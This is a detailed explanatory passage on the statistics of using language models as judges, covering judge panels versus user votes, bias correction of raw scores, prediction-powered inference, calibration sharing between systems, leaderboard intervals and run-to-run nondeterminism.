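The study covered 4,000 comparisons between nine systems, each with one user's vote. Five judges saw every pair of answers in both orders, and a judge's verdict counted as a tie if it changed with the order. The median tau between the judges' rankings of the systems and the users' ranking was 0.67. Han and Kim had expected it to be above 0.8, even though they thought the judges would disagree with many individual votes. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 each ordered only 2 of the 36 pairs of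 systems differently from users, while GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 differently.

They then looked at the 23 pairs of systems for which users had a statistically significant preference. The table shows how many of these gave a significant winner under each method, and how often it was the users' choice. For two judges together, both had to find the same significant winner:

| Judge or judges | Tau | Pairs with a winner | Same winner as users |
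|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 23 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 19 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 17 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | – | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna | – | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | – | 8 | 7 |
| Majority of all five | 0.78 | 21 | 20 |

The test of confirmation across companies used three judges: Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna. On average, 80% of the winners chosen by one judge were correct, compared with 90% of those confirmed by two. All of this gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from confirming each other because both were wrong about the same pair. Adding Luna to either of them left only 8 of the 23 comparisons with a winner.

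A team that sees few confirmed results can tell that something is wrong with at least one judge, but not which one. When two judges agree, the team can't tell whether they are right or have both made the same error.

Collecting more verdicts from a weaker judge did not make it as reliable as a better one. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably identified the system users preferred on 22 of the 23 pairs. Luna failed to do so on 16 pairs, even with the largest samples tested (up to 100 verdicts).

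The three judges also tended to disagree with users on the same comparisons. When none of them called a tie, all three rejected the user's choice 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. But as with Arena's finding about unanimous judges, one user vote per comparison isn't enough to separate shared bias from unusual choices by users. Han and Kim think user noise explains a substantial part of the effect, because once the votes for each pair of systems were added up, all three judges picked the wrong winner for only one pair.

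The benefit of confirmation in this study depends entirely on Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, citing logistical reasons. The votes measure what users liked, so the low agreement of Opus and Sonnet doesn't show that their verdicts were less accurate than Haiku's.

### The average judge and the best judge

Whether a panel improves on a single judge depends on which judge it replaces. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so a team that picked one at random would expect to gain 4.5 points by using all nine. On SNLI, a team that already knew the best judge would lose 6.5 points by using the panel instead, because weaker judges would often outvote the best one.

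The best judge can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on SNLI, but on MNLI it was right only 68.3% of the time, 3.7 points below the panel. A team that can't test a judge on its own task can therefore use a panel to reduce the risk of relying on a weak one.

Other studies mostly fit this pattern. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the combined ratings of ten judges correlated with human ratings at 0.89, while single judges averaged 0.65. *SLMJury* (2026) tested all ten possible panels of three from its five best small judges. The panels were right between 88.8% and 89.6% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge. Rao and Callison-Burch took the median verdict of several judges and never found a significant improvement over the most accurate judge.

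Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) report a clear exception in *GradeLegal*. They had models grade German law exams from 0 to 18 and measured agreement with expert graders using a kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. Panels of open models scored up to 0.15 higher than their best member, possibly because averaging a strict grade with a lenient one brings the result closer to the right level, which can't happen with yes-or-no verdicts. But 0.15 is the largest gain they found, and they had only 71 exam scripts in criminal law and 16 in public law, so part of it may be luck.

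Agreement within a panel is a poor substitute for this kind of comparison with experts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, cites a panel of three judges that agreed with each other more than three examiners did with one another, and notes that this doesn't show that the judges agreed with the examiners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small program to bring ten judges' ratings closer together. One version, which lacked information about how much each answer resembled the judge's own, reduced the spread between judges by 66% but lowered their average correlation with people from 0.65 to 0.51.

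### When to add a judge and when to pay for labels

A team that can afford some human labels should usually buy them before paying for a larger panel, because the labels help it choose the better judge. Suppose one judge is right on 84% of items and another on 78%, and on 20% of items exactly one of them is right. In a random sample of 300 labelled items, the better judge will score higher about 99% of the time. If the true difference is only one point, it will score higher about 65% of the time, but choosing the wrong judge then lowers accuracy by only one point.

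The same labels can show whether a second judge is worth paying for. In *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) divide the labels into three parts. They use the first to learn how often each combination of verdicts is right, and the second to measure how much each additional judge reduces the error. They add judges one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the error most, until no remaining judge would reduce it by more than a set amount. They then test the finished panel on the third part. A judge that helps only on certain kinds of items, such as unsafe requests, can be called for those alone.

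On seven tasks with yes-or-no labels or a choice between two answers, using every judge was more accurate than the best single judge on three tasks and less accurate on the other four. Panels built by this method used between 1 and 3.5 judges per item on average. They matched or beat the best single judge on six of the seven tasks, with gains of up to 5.9 points.

Even without labels, a second judge from another company is a cheap way to detect a bad judge, and a third can suggest which of the two to doubt. There is little reason to add many more. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff combined judges' ratings of sentiment and toxicity, most of the reduction in bias came from the second judge, and judges beyond the third added little.

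If people can check some of the items, they can find more errors by starting with those on which the judges disagree. On Kohli's MNLI items, checking the 681 on which the judges were split would have found 251 of the panel's 280 errors, while checking the same number at random would have found about 191. The other 29 errors were on items where all nine judges gave the same wrong label. To find errors like these, people also have to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts.

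For factual claims, better evidence can help more than extra judges. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases where judges without sources are likely to miss the same false claim, and has their "accept" verdicts checked against sources. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, giving a single judge the source raised its balanced accuracy by about 20 points.

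## Turning verdicts into a score that can be reported

However many judges a team uses, it usually reports one number, the share of answers that the verdicts mark correct. This raw score is a biased estimate of the share that really are correct. Human labels can remove the bias, but judging more answers doesn't, because the judge makes the same kinds of error on all of them.

### Why the raw score is biased

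The answers that a judge marks correct include correct ones that it recognised and incorrect ones that it let through. If θ is the true share of correct answers, the raw score p is on average

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, this gives:

| True share correct | Average raw score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
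| 0.40 | 0.54 | +0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

A weak system produces many wrong answers that the judge can accept by mistake, so its score is too high. A strong system produces many right answers that the judge can reject by mistake, so its score is too low. The mistakes cancel when θ equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), which is 0.75 here. For the judge in the earlier table of 200 answers, they cancel at 80%. That judge wrongly accepted 15 answers and wrongly rejected 15, so its raw score of 80% was correct. The same judge would score a system that is right 60% of the time at about 69%.

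The raw score also understates differences between systems. In the table above, raising the true share from 0.40 to 0.60 raises the raw score by only 12 points.

### The correction

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Collecting the terms in θ turns the equation above into

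p = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge above produces a raw score of 0.66, the corrected score is (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 0.60. Counting answers confirms this. If 6,000 of 10,000 answers are correct, the judge accepts 5,400 of them and 1,200 of the other 4,000, for a total of 6,600. The correction applies only to the total, so the team still doesn't know which verdicts are wrong.

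The divisor, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts correct and incorrect answers equally often. When J is 0, the raw score contains no information about θ.

The team estimates both rates from a calibration set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. The corrected score estimates how those people would have labelled all the answers, including any mistakes they tend to make. With more than two categories, the team needs a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each human label, which requires enough human-labelled answers in every category.

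The corrected rate depends especially heavily on the judge's specificity when the behaviour being counted is rare. *SysAdmin* (2026) applies the correction to the share of test runs in which a judge flags power-seeking by an AI model. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 flags 6% of runs. The corrected rate is 2.3% if the judge's specificity is 0.96, 1.2% if it is 0.95, and zero if it is 0.94. Distinguishing between these specificities would take thousands of labelled runs without power-seeking.

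### The interval and the human labels it needs

Lee and colleagues' confidence interval starts from the variance of the corrected score:

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here q₁ is the sensitivity, q₀ is the specificity, and n is the number of answers with only a verdict. The calibration set contains m₁ answers that people marked correct and m₀ that they marked incorrect. The first term is the uncertainty from judging a limited number of answers. The second comes from estimating the specificity, which matters more when many answers are wrong, and the third from estimating the sensitivity, which matters more when many are right. Dividing by J² magnifies all three. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side. (The published version also adds a success and a failure to each calibration count and shifts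 the centre slightly, which helps with small samples.)

In the worked example, 10,000 verdicts and 100 labels of each kind give 0.60 ± 0.085. The calibration set accounts for 97% of the variance, so judging another 10,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues simulated the same judge with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. Their interval contained the true score about 95% of the time at each of the 21 true scores they tried. At all but a few of those scores, an interval around the raw score almost always missed the true one.

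The table shows roughly how many randomly chosen answers people must label to get within 5 points either way, if the true score is 0.60 and verdicts are unlimited:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 2,020 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 680 |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | 590 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 220 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 90 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected score is zero, and their method cuts off the part of the interval below zero. Scores in the middle of the range need more labels for an interval that narrow.

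About 370 human labels would give the same precision without any judge, so using any of the first three judges in the table takes more labels than using none. The correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though a random sample of human labels already gives an estimate of the score. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 before the correction can give a more precise score than using the same labels directly. At 0.9, it does so only for true scores between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Arena votes was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where its verdicts matched people's more closely.

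A team can narrow the interval by choosing how many correct and incorrect answers to include. When both error rates are small, the best ratio of incorrect to correct ones is approximately

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √((1 − q₀) / (1 − q₁))

In the worked example, the ratio of incorrect to correct answers is 0.89, which gives an almost even split of 94 incorrect and 106 correct answers out of 200. If the raw score were 0.84, the ratio would be 0.33, and using 50 incorrect and 150 correct answers would narrow the interval from ±9.0 to ±7.6 points. Lee and colleagues suggest first estimating the error rates from a pilot of about ten incorrect and ten correct answers.

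Nobody knows which kind an answer is until someone has labelled it, so the rule is easiest to follow when the team already has a stock of labelled answers to choose from. Choosing answers by the judge's verdict is a mistake, because a set made up mostly of answers the judge rejected would make the judge's specificity look too high.

The team may also need labels to shortlist judges, fit the correction and choose among the resulting methods. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) counts all of these labels against a single budget. If a team with 300 labels uses 100 to pick a judge, it should calculate the width of its interval from the remaining 200.

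### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) corrects the score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the system's answers, and the team subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the raw score. If the judge marks 132 of 200 sampled answers correct and people mark 120, the error is 0.06, and a raw score of 0.66 becomes 0.60. A tuned version called PPI++ starts from the human score on the sample and adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's score on the other answers and its score on the sample. The weaker the judge, the smaller the adjustment, so a useless judge does little harm. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, even the plain version is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen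 correction, and the tuned version is as precise as any standard method can be. For the judge in the worked example, PPI++ needs about 230 labels to get within 5 points, instead of 590. But the labelled sample must have the same share of correct answers as the set being scored, whereas Rogan–Gladen only needs the judge's error rates to stay the same. If the labels came from a system that is right 75% of the time, this judge's average error on them would be zero, and plain prediction-powered inference would leave the 0.66 uncorrected.

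Chen, Lu and colleagues also tested these methods on Arena votes for three pairs of models, using 10% of the votes, or about 40 to 50 per pair, as labels. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The usual formula applied to the labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added almost nothing. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted these votes weakly, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

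*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the same approach to scores for search systems, where people label individual documents but the score measures the results of a whole query.

### A limit on how many labels a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it judges, even unlimited verdicts can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half. The theorem assumes that labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no, that people label a random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the labels and verdicts, not the content of the questions. It also assumes that the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

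Judges with the same agreement rate can save different numbers of human labels. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a judge's verdicts on its answers are also right 90% of the time. A judge could reach that rate by accepting every answer without reading it, but it would save no human labels. The most useful judge with the same rate accepts no wrong answers and rejects one in nine correct ones. It would reduce the number of human labels needed from 1,000 to about 560.

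The number of human labels needed depends on the correlation, ρ, between the verdicts and the true labels. With unlimited verdicts, the best method needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as using people alone. The theorem follows because ρ² can't exceed one half under its assumptions. In the worked example, ρ² is about 0.39, so the number of human labels needed falls from 370 to about 230.

In experiments, the savings were often smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues used models' answers to MMLU questions in place of the answer key. The verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 saved nearly half of the labels for some models but never reached half. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, and allowed Llama-3.1-405B to save slightly more than half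 of the labels for a model about 5 points less accurate than itself.

The limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, it could in principle reduce the number of labels needed by up to three quarters. A judge that has the correct answer in its prompt may do even better. Dorner and colleagues also suggest dividing the questions into groups and sampling each separately, but in their tests of leading models this rarely reduced the labels needed by more than half either. The theorem matters most for new models that may be better than any available judge.

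### One calibration set for two systems

The Rogan–Gladen correction needs only the judge's error rates, but rates measured on one system's labeled answers may not hold for another system. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both systems, but its specificity is 0.7 for the first and 0.8 for the second, whose mistakes are easier to spot. If both systems have a raw score of 0.66, the corrected score is 0.60 for the first and (0.66 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1), or about 0.66, for the second. A team that reused the first system's rates would report 0.60 for both and miss the difference of 6 points.

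Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a formula for the error. If Δq₁ and Δq₀ are the new system's sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, the corrected score is off by

(θ × Δq₁ − (1 − θ) × Δq₀) / J

where J is the borrowed value. With a weak judge, J is small and a slight mismatch becomes a large error.

Fiedler compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The benchmark's answer key served as the human labels. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, as estimated with Mistral Large as the judge. The brackets contain 95% intervals, and the last two rows use twice as many labels as the row above them:

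| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) |

In biology, using Qwen's rates for Gemma turned Gemma's 5-point lead into a 33-point deficit, with an interval that excluded the true difference. Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, rejected Gemma's correct answers just as often, despite belonging to the same family.

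PPI++ found the right winner but overstated the lead. The published error rates imply that Gemma was about 13 points ahead on the calibration questions, so the overstatement probably came largely from an unlucky split of the questions. When the judge is weak, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels, so its estimate is subject to their sampling error.

Raw scores can also give the right difference between two models by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large scored Gemma at 72% and Qwen at 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

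Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system, with intervals, before reusing a calibration set. If the two values clearly differ, the systems shouldn't share a set, but similar values don't prove that sharing is safe, partly because J can stay the same while sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions. A judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 has the same J as the judge in the worked example, but a raw score of 0.66 from it corrects to 0.77. Similarly, on engineering questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but Mistral Large's specificity was clearly lower for Gemma than for Qwen. Sharing the rates turned a true lead of 1 point into an estimated lead of 21. Teams should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity individually.

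Fiedler also advises reports to state whether a score is corrected and by which method, how large the calibration set is, and whether systems share it. Reports should also give the judge's error rates and state which sources of uncertainty the interval covers, since it may leave out variation between runs of the same judge. When J is low or differs between systems, evaluators should make a weaker claim rather than switch to whichever method gives the most favourable result.

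A judge's error rates can also differ between kinds of answer from the same system. Lee and colleagues suggest correcting the scores for short and long responses separately, then combining them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise allows the judge's error rates to vary between groups of outputs. Using more groups leaves fewer labels for estimating the error rates in each one.

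Separate calibration adds noise that can make a good ranking worse. Lee and colleagues ranked six older models by their Arena win rates, using 100 random splits of the votes. With 10% of the votes as labels, the correction raised the share of perfectly ordered rankings from 0% to 37% with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, but lowered it from 86% to 46% with GPT-4.1. With 40% as labels, the correction raised the share for GPT-4.1 from 61% to 75%.

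### Intervals on leaderboard ratings

Leaderboards often show an interval around each rating, but it may account only for chance in which comparisons the judge saw. Researchers usually compute such intervals by resampling the comparisons many times, and a judge's systematic bias is present in every resample. Kargi and Salinas (2026) note in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* that on Arena-Hard, one judge gave a Gemini 2.5 model a win rate of 79.0% ± 2 and another gave it 49.1% ± 2.5, which moved the model from second place to eighth.

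Kargi and Salinas instead measure how wrong a judge's ratings have been for other models. They used eight judges and 55 models that had ratings from human votes. For each model in a calibration group, they divided the gap between its judge-based and human ratings by the resampling error. They found the multiple of that error that covers about 90% of these models and used it to set the interval for a new model. This method, called split conformal prediction, needs no human votes on the new model.

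The resulting intervals were typically 132 to 261 points wide, depending on the judge. Most judges ranked the models in nearly the right order, but all eight tended to rate strong models too high and weak ones too low, partly because a narrow win counted as much as a decisive one. Kargi and Salinas therefore converted each difference in the judge's scores into a probability of winning, using a formula fitted to human votes on other models. This reduced the average rating error from 45.9 to 17.9 points and the typical interval width to between 74 and 143 points. Even a 74-point interval extends 37 points above and below the estimate, and a model with a 37-point lead wins only about 55% of votes.

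The 90% coverage is an average over new models that resemble those in the calibration group, and it may not hold for a particular model family. It can also fail if the prompts change or a different kind of model appears, so Kargi and Salinas advise recalibrating with new human votes after either change.

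## Asking the same judge again

A judge can return a different verdict on the same item an hour later, even with the same model version and prompt and a temperature of zero. The intervals in the previous section mostly treat each verdict as fixed and so don't account for this variation.

### Why temperature zero isn't enough

At temperature zero the software always picks the most likely token, so any variation has to come from the probabilities, which can shift slightly because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000 twice and ends with 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 1,000.8 to 1,001. Real processors keep more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones, and a large language model performs billions of additions for every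 token.

The order of addition depends on how busy the server is. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time into a batch. Kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic, split long sums into pieces, and the split can change with the size of the batch. The sums for a prompt may therefore be rounded differently when it shares the server with forty other requests than when it shares it with three.

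The differences are tiny, and they matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely. If "sound" has a probability of 0.41203 and "flawed" has 0.41202, different rounding can put "flawed" ahead. The model then continues from a different word, which can change the rest of its reasoning and the verdict. If a judge writes hundreds of tokens before its verdict, this can happen at any of them.

Horace He and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab. They sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, as msuiche notes in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. When the team switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

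The main cause of this variation is the changing load on the server, which a customer cannot see or control. Many engineers, including the software developer Willison (2025), had blamed processor cores that run in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order. Willison quotes the paper's reply that a model's calculation usually contains no step that would make this order matter. *Pinned and Still Unstable* lists two other possible causes. A provider may run one model on several generations of chips, and some models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, where other requests in the batch can affect which ones are used.

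### What the fix costs and who can use it

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't use the fastest method for each batch size. The Thinking Machines version slowed the model by 61.5%, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). LMSYS develops SGLang, a free program for running language models on a server, and reduced the average slowdown to 34% with two of the three kernel sets it tested. In its tests with Qwen3-8B, 50 trials of one kind of prompt produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. With a set seed, deterministic mode also works at temperatures above zero, so a team could use it to reproduce a vote among sampled answers.

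vLLM, another free serving program, offers the same feature. Its documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still describes the feature as a beta version, but it now works on more hardware. An earlier version of the page required NVIDIA chips of the H100 generation or newer, while the current one adds older NVIDIA chips and some from AMD and Intel. The tested models include large ones such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b.

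In both programs, the team turns the feature on with a single setting when it starts the server. The team has to control the server, so this works for open models on hardware it owns or rents. A customer who calls Claude, GPT or Gemini over the internet can't change the provider's kernels.

The setting may also not work as intended. In *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tested vLLM's first version of the feature and found that none of the small models they tried was batch-invariant, although they did not try the model the feature's developers had used.

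Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, had an open model rank ten solutions to each of a set of arithmetic problems, with vLLM's setting switched on. Among readable replies, two passes gave identical rankings 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, and 89.3% of the time when it was also running eight other streams of requests. The test covered one model on vLLM 0.11.0, and later versions may do better. A team that needs exact repeats should test for them under the load it expects.

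### Ten runs of four judges

*Pinned and Still Unstable*, by Ayyagari of Google, measures how much judges' verdicts still vary when a team takes the usual precautions of fixing the model version and setting the temperature to zero. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on the same stored answers. The judges compared answers from ten candidate models with a reference answer, on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, and scored answers to MT-Bench from 1 to 10.

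The flip rate in this study is the chance that two runs of the same judge disagree on an item, and a change to or from a tie counts. For MT-Bench, an item is a pair of candidates answering the same question, and a flip means that a different candidate has the higher score or that a tie appears or disappears:

| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench, first questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
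| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 14.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |

(Ayyagari stopped Sonnet 4.6's AlpacaEval run early to save money.)

The judges gave the same verdict every time on most comparisons. Gemini's verdict varied on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Multiplying these figures gives the overall disagreement rate of 4.9% in the table. When verdicts varied, two runs disagreed between 34% and 40% of the time for every judge in both sets of comparisons, so the judges differed mainly in how often their verdicts varied at all.

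The rankings changed little between runs. For every judge, the same candidate came first in all ten runs, and no candidate switched between beating the reference and losing to it. Gemini's top three and top five also contained the same models every time. Lower down, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their order in four of the ten runs.

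The two Sonnet judges were less stable. On Arena-Hard, more than half of the pairs of runs had different candidates in Sonnet 4.5's top three, and the same was true of Sonnet 4.6's top five. Even Haiku's top five differed in at least 36% of pairs, although its flip rate was only 0.13%, because the candidates in fifth and sixth place were almost exactly tied. A judge with a low flip rate can therefore still rank nearly equal candidates differently from run to run.

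Ayyagari then asked how much of the uncertainty in a ranking came from the judge and how much from the choice of prompts. The method was to build thousands of imaginary leaderboards by drawing prompts at random from the real set, runs at random from the ten, or both. Two neighbours counted as unresolved if their order held in fewer than 95% of these leaderboards. With ten candidates there are nine pairs of neighbours:

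| Arena-Hard judge | Unresolved, varying only the prompts | Unresolved, varying only the runs | Unresolved, varying both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Accounting for the judge's variation as well as variation between prompts left at most one more pair unresolved, and no additional pairs on AlpacaEval. These leaderboards would have been almost as uncertain if the judge had been perfectly consistent.

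Suppose a judge accepts half of a system's answers to 1,000 prompts, and two runs of the judge disagree on 5% of them. The 95% interval for the share of answers it would accept across all such prompts is about ±3.1 points, and the judge's variation between runs accounts for a tenth of the variance. Running the judge five times on every answer and averaging the verdicts would narrow the interval to ±3.0 points. Using the same 5,000 calls to judge answers to 5,000 different prompts would narrow it to ±1.4 points.

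The differences between judges are less certain than they look in the table. Ayyagari did not prevent the provider from reusing stored replies. Reuse would make a judge seem steadier than it is, and it may have affected some judges more than others. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning allowance the platform permits. Switching judges also changed the results more than rerunning the same judge did. Of 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating an older one, 12 held in all ten of Gemini's runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge.

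### Why another study found far worse figures

Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a judge can tell from the first part of a solution whether its final answer will be correct. They preregistered their tests, meaning that they fixed in advance how repeatable the judge had to be before they would use its results. It failed each time, so the planned research never got started:

| Test | Required | Result |
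|---|---|---|
| Rank four solutions again after swapping the meanings of the labels A and B | Median rank correlation of 0.90 | −0.63 |
| Rank four solutions again in the same session, averaging over both labellings | Median rank correlation of 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Rank ten solutions again a day later | 99% of rankings identical | 78% |

In the first test, a Qwen model answered A or B to show whether it expected a solution to be correct. Zhu and Zhang scored each solution by the probability of the "correct" label, then ranked the four solutions to each problem by score. When they swapped which letter meant "correct", the typical score moved by only 0.023, but the typical ranking was closer to the reverse of the original than to the original. The model tended to favour one letter for correct solutions and the other for incorrect ones. Another comparison of the two labellings in the same paper found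 a weak positive correlation of 0.21, so the swap probably scrambled the rankings without reliably reversing them.

Averaging the two labellings cancels most of this bias, and in the second test the typical score moved by less than 0.007 between repeats. The rankings still changed because the solutions were almost tied. In the typical group, the two closest scores were less than a billionth apart. The problems were too easy to produce much variety, and on 84% of them the four solutions were either all correct or all incorrect.

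The required median correlation of 0.90 was also very strict. If four solutions have no ties, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation to 0.8, so most groups have to keep exactly the same order to reach that median.

In the third test, the judge instead wrote out a ranking of ten solutions. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and reversing any one of them makes the whole ranking count as changed. Of the 100 rankings, 22 changed, and 11 of those differed only by a swap of two neighbours. The solution in first place stayed the same in 95. The order changed in 64 of the 4,500 pairs, or 1.4%, which is within the range of flip rates in Ayyagari's study. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but most of the gap between "78% identical" and "5% flips" comes from what each study counted as a change.

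Zhu and Zhang found that the judge's rankings varied almost as much within a few hours as from one day to the next. They had at first suspected that something changed at the provider overnight, so they sent the same 100 requests five times on each of two days. The median share of identical rankings was 80.5% for two rounds on the same day and 80.0% for two rounds on different days. In a second experiment over five days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%.

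Other providers' models had the same problem. With the same requests, the typical share of identical rankings within a day was 87.9% for DeepSeek, 85.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral. The models differ in ability, so these figures compare only their stability.

No hosted judge in the study could have met the thresholds. Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls would have shown this before they made nearly 53,000 attempts. They recommend measuring how much a judge varies and how far apart the candidates' scores are before setting a threshold.

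### Repeated scores and sampled verdicts

Judges vary more when the temperature is above zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models three times each with sampling turned on. The judges decided whether summaries were consistent with their source articles (the SummaC dataset) and which of two chatbots did better in a conversation (MT-Bench). The table gives agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and balanced accuracy on SummaC:

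| Judge | Agreement, SummaC | Agreement, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the items. Taking the majority of three runs raised accuracy for every judge. Turning sampling off (temperature zero) lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, which is no larger than the ordinary variation between single runs. The results therefore support taking a majority more strongly than they support Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning sampling off makes verdicts less accurate.

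*The Coin Flip Judge?* used many more repeats on fewer items. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each judged 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The paper calls this the flip rate, but it is a different quantity from Ayyagari's. If a judge gives the less common of two verdicts 13.6% of the time, two of its runs disagree 23.5% of the time.

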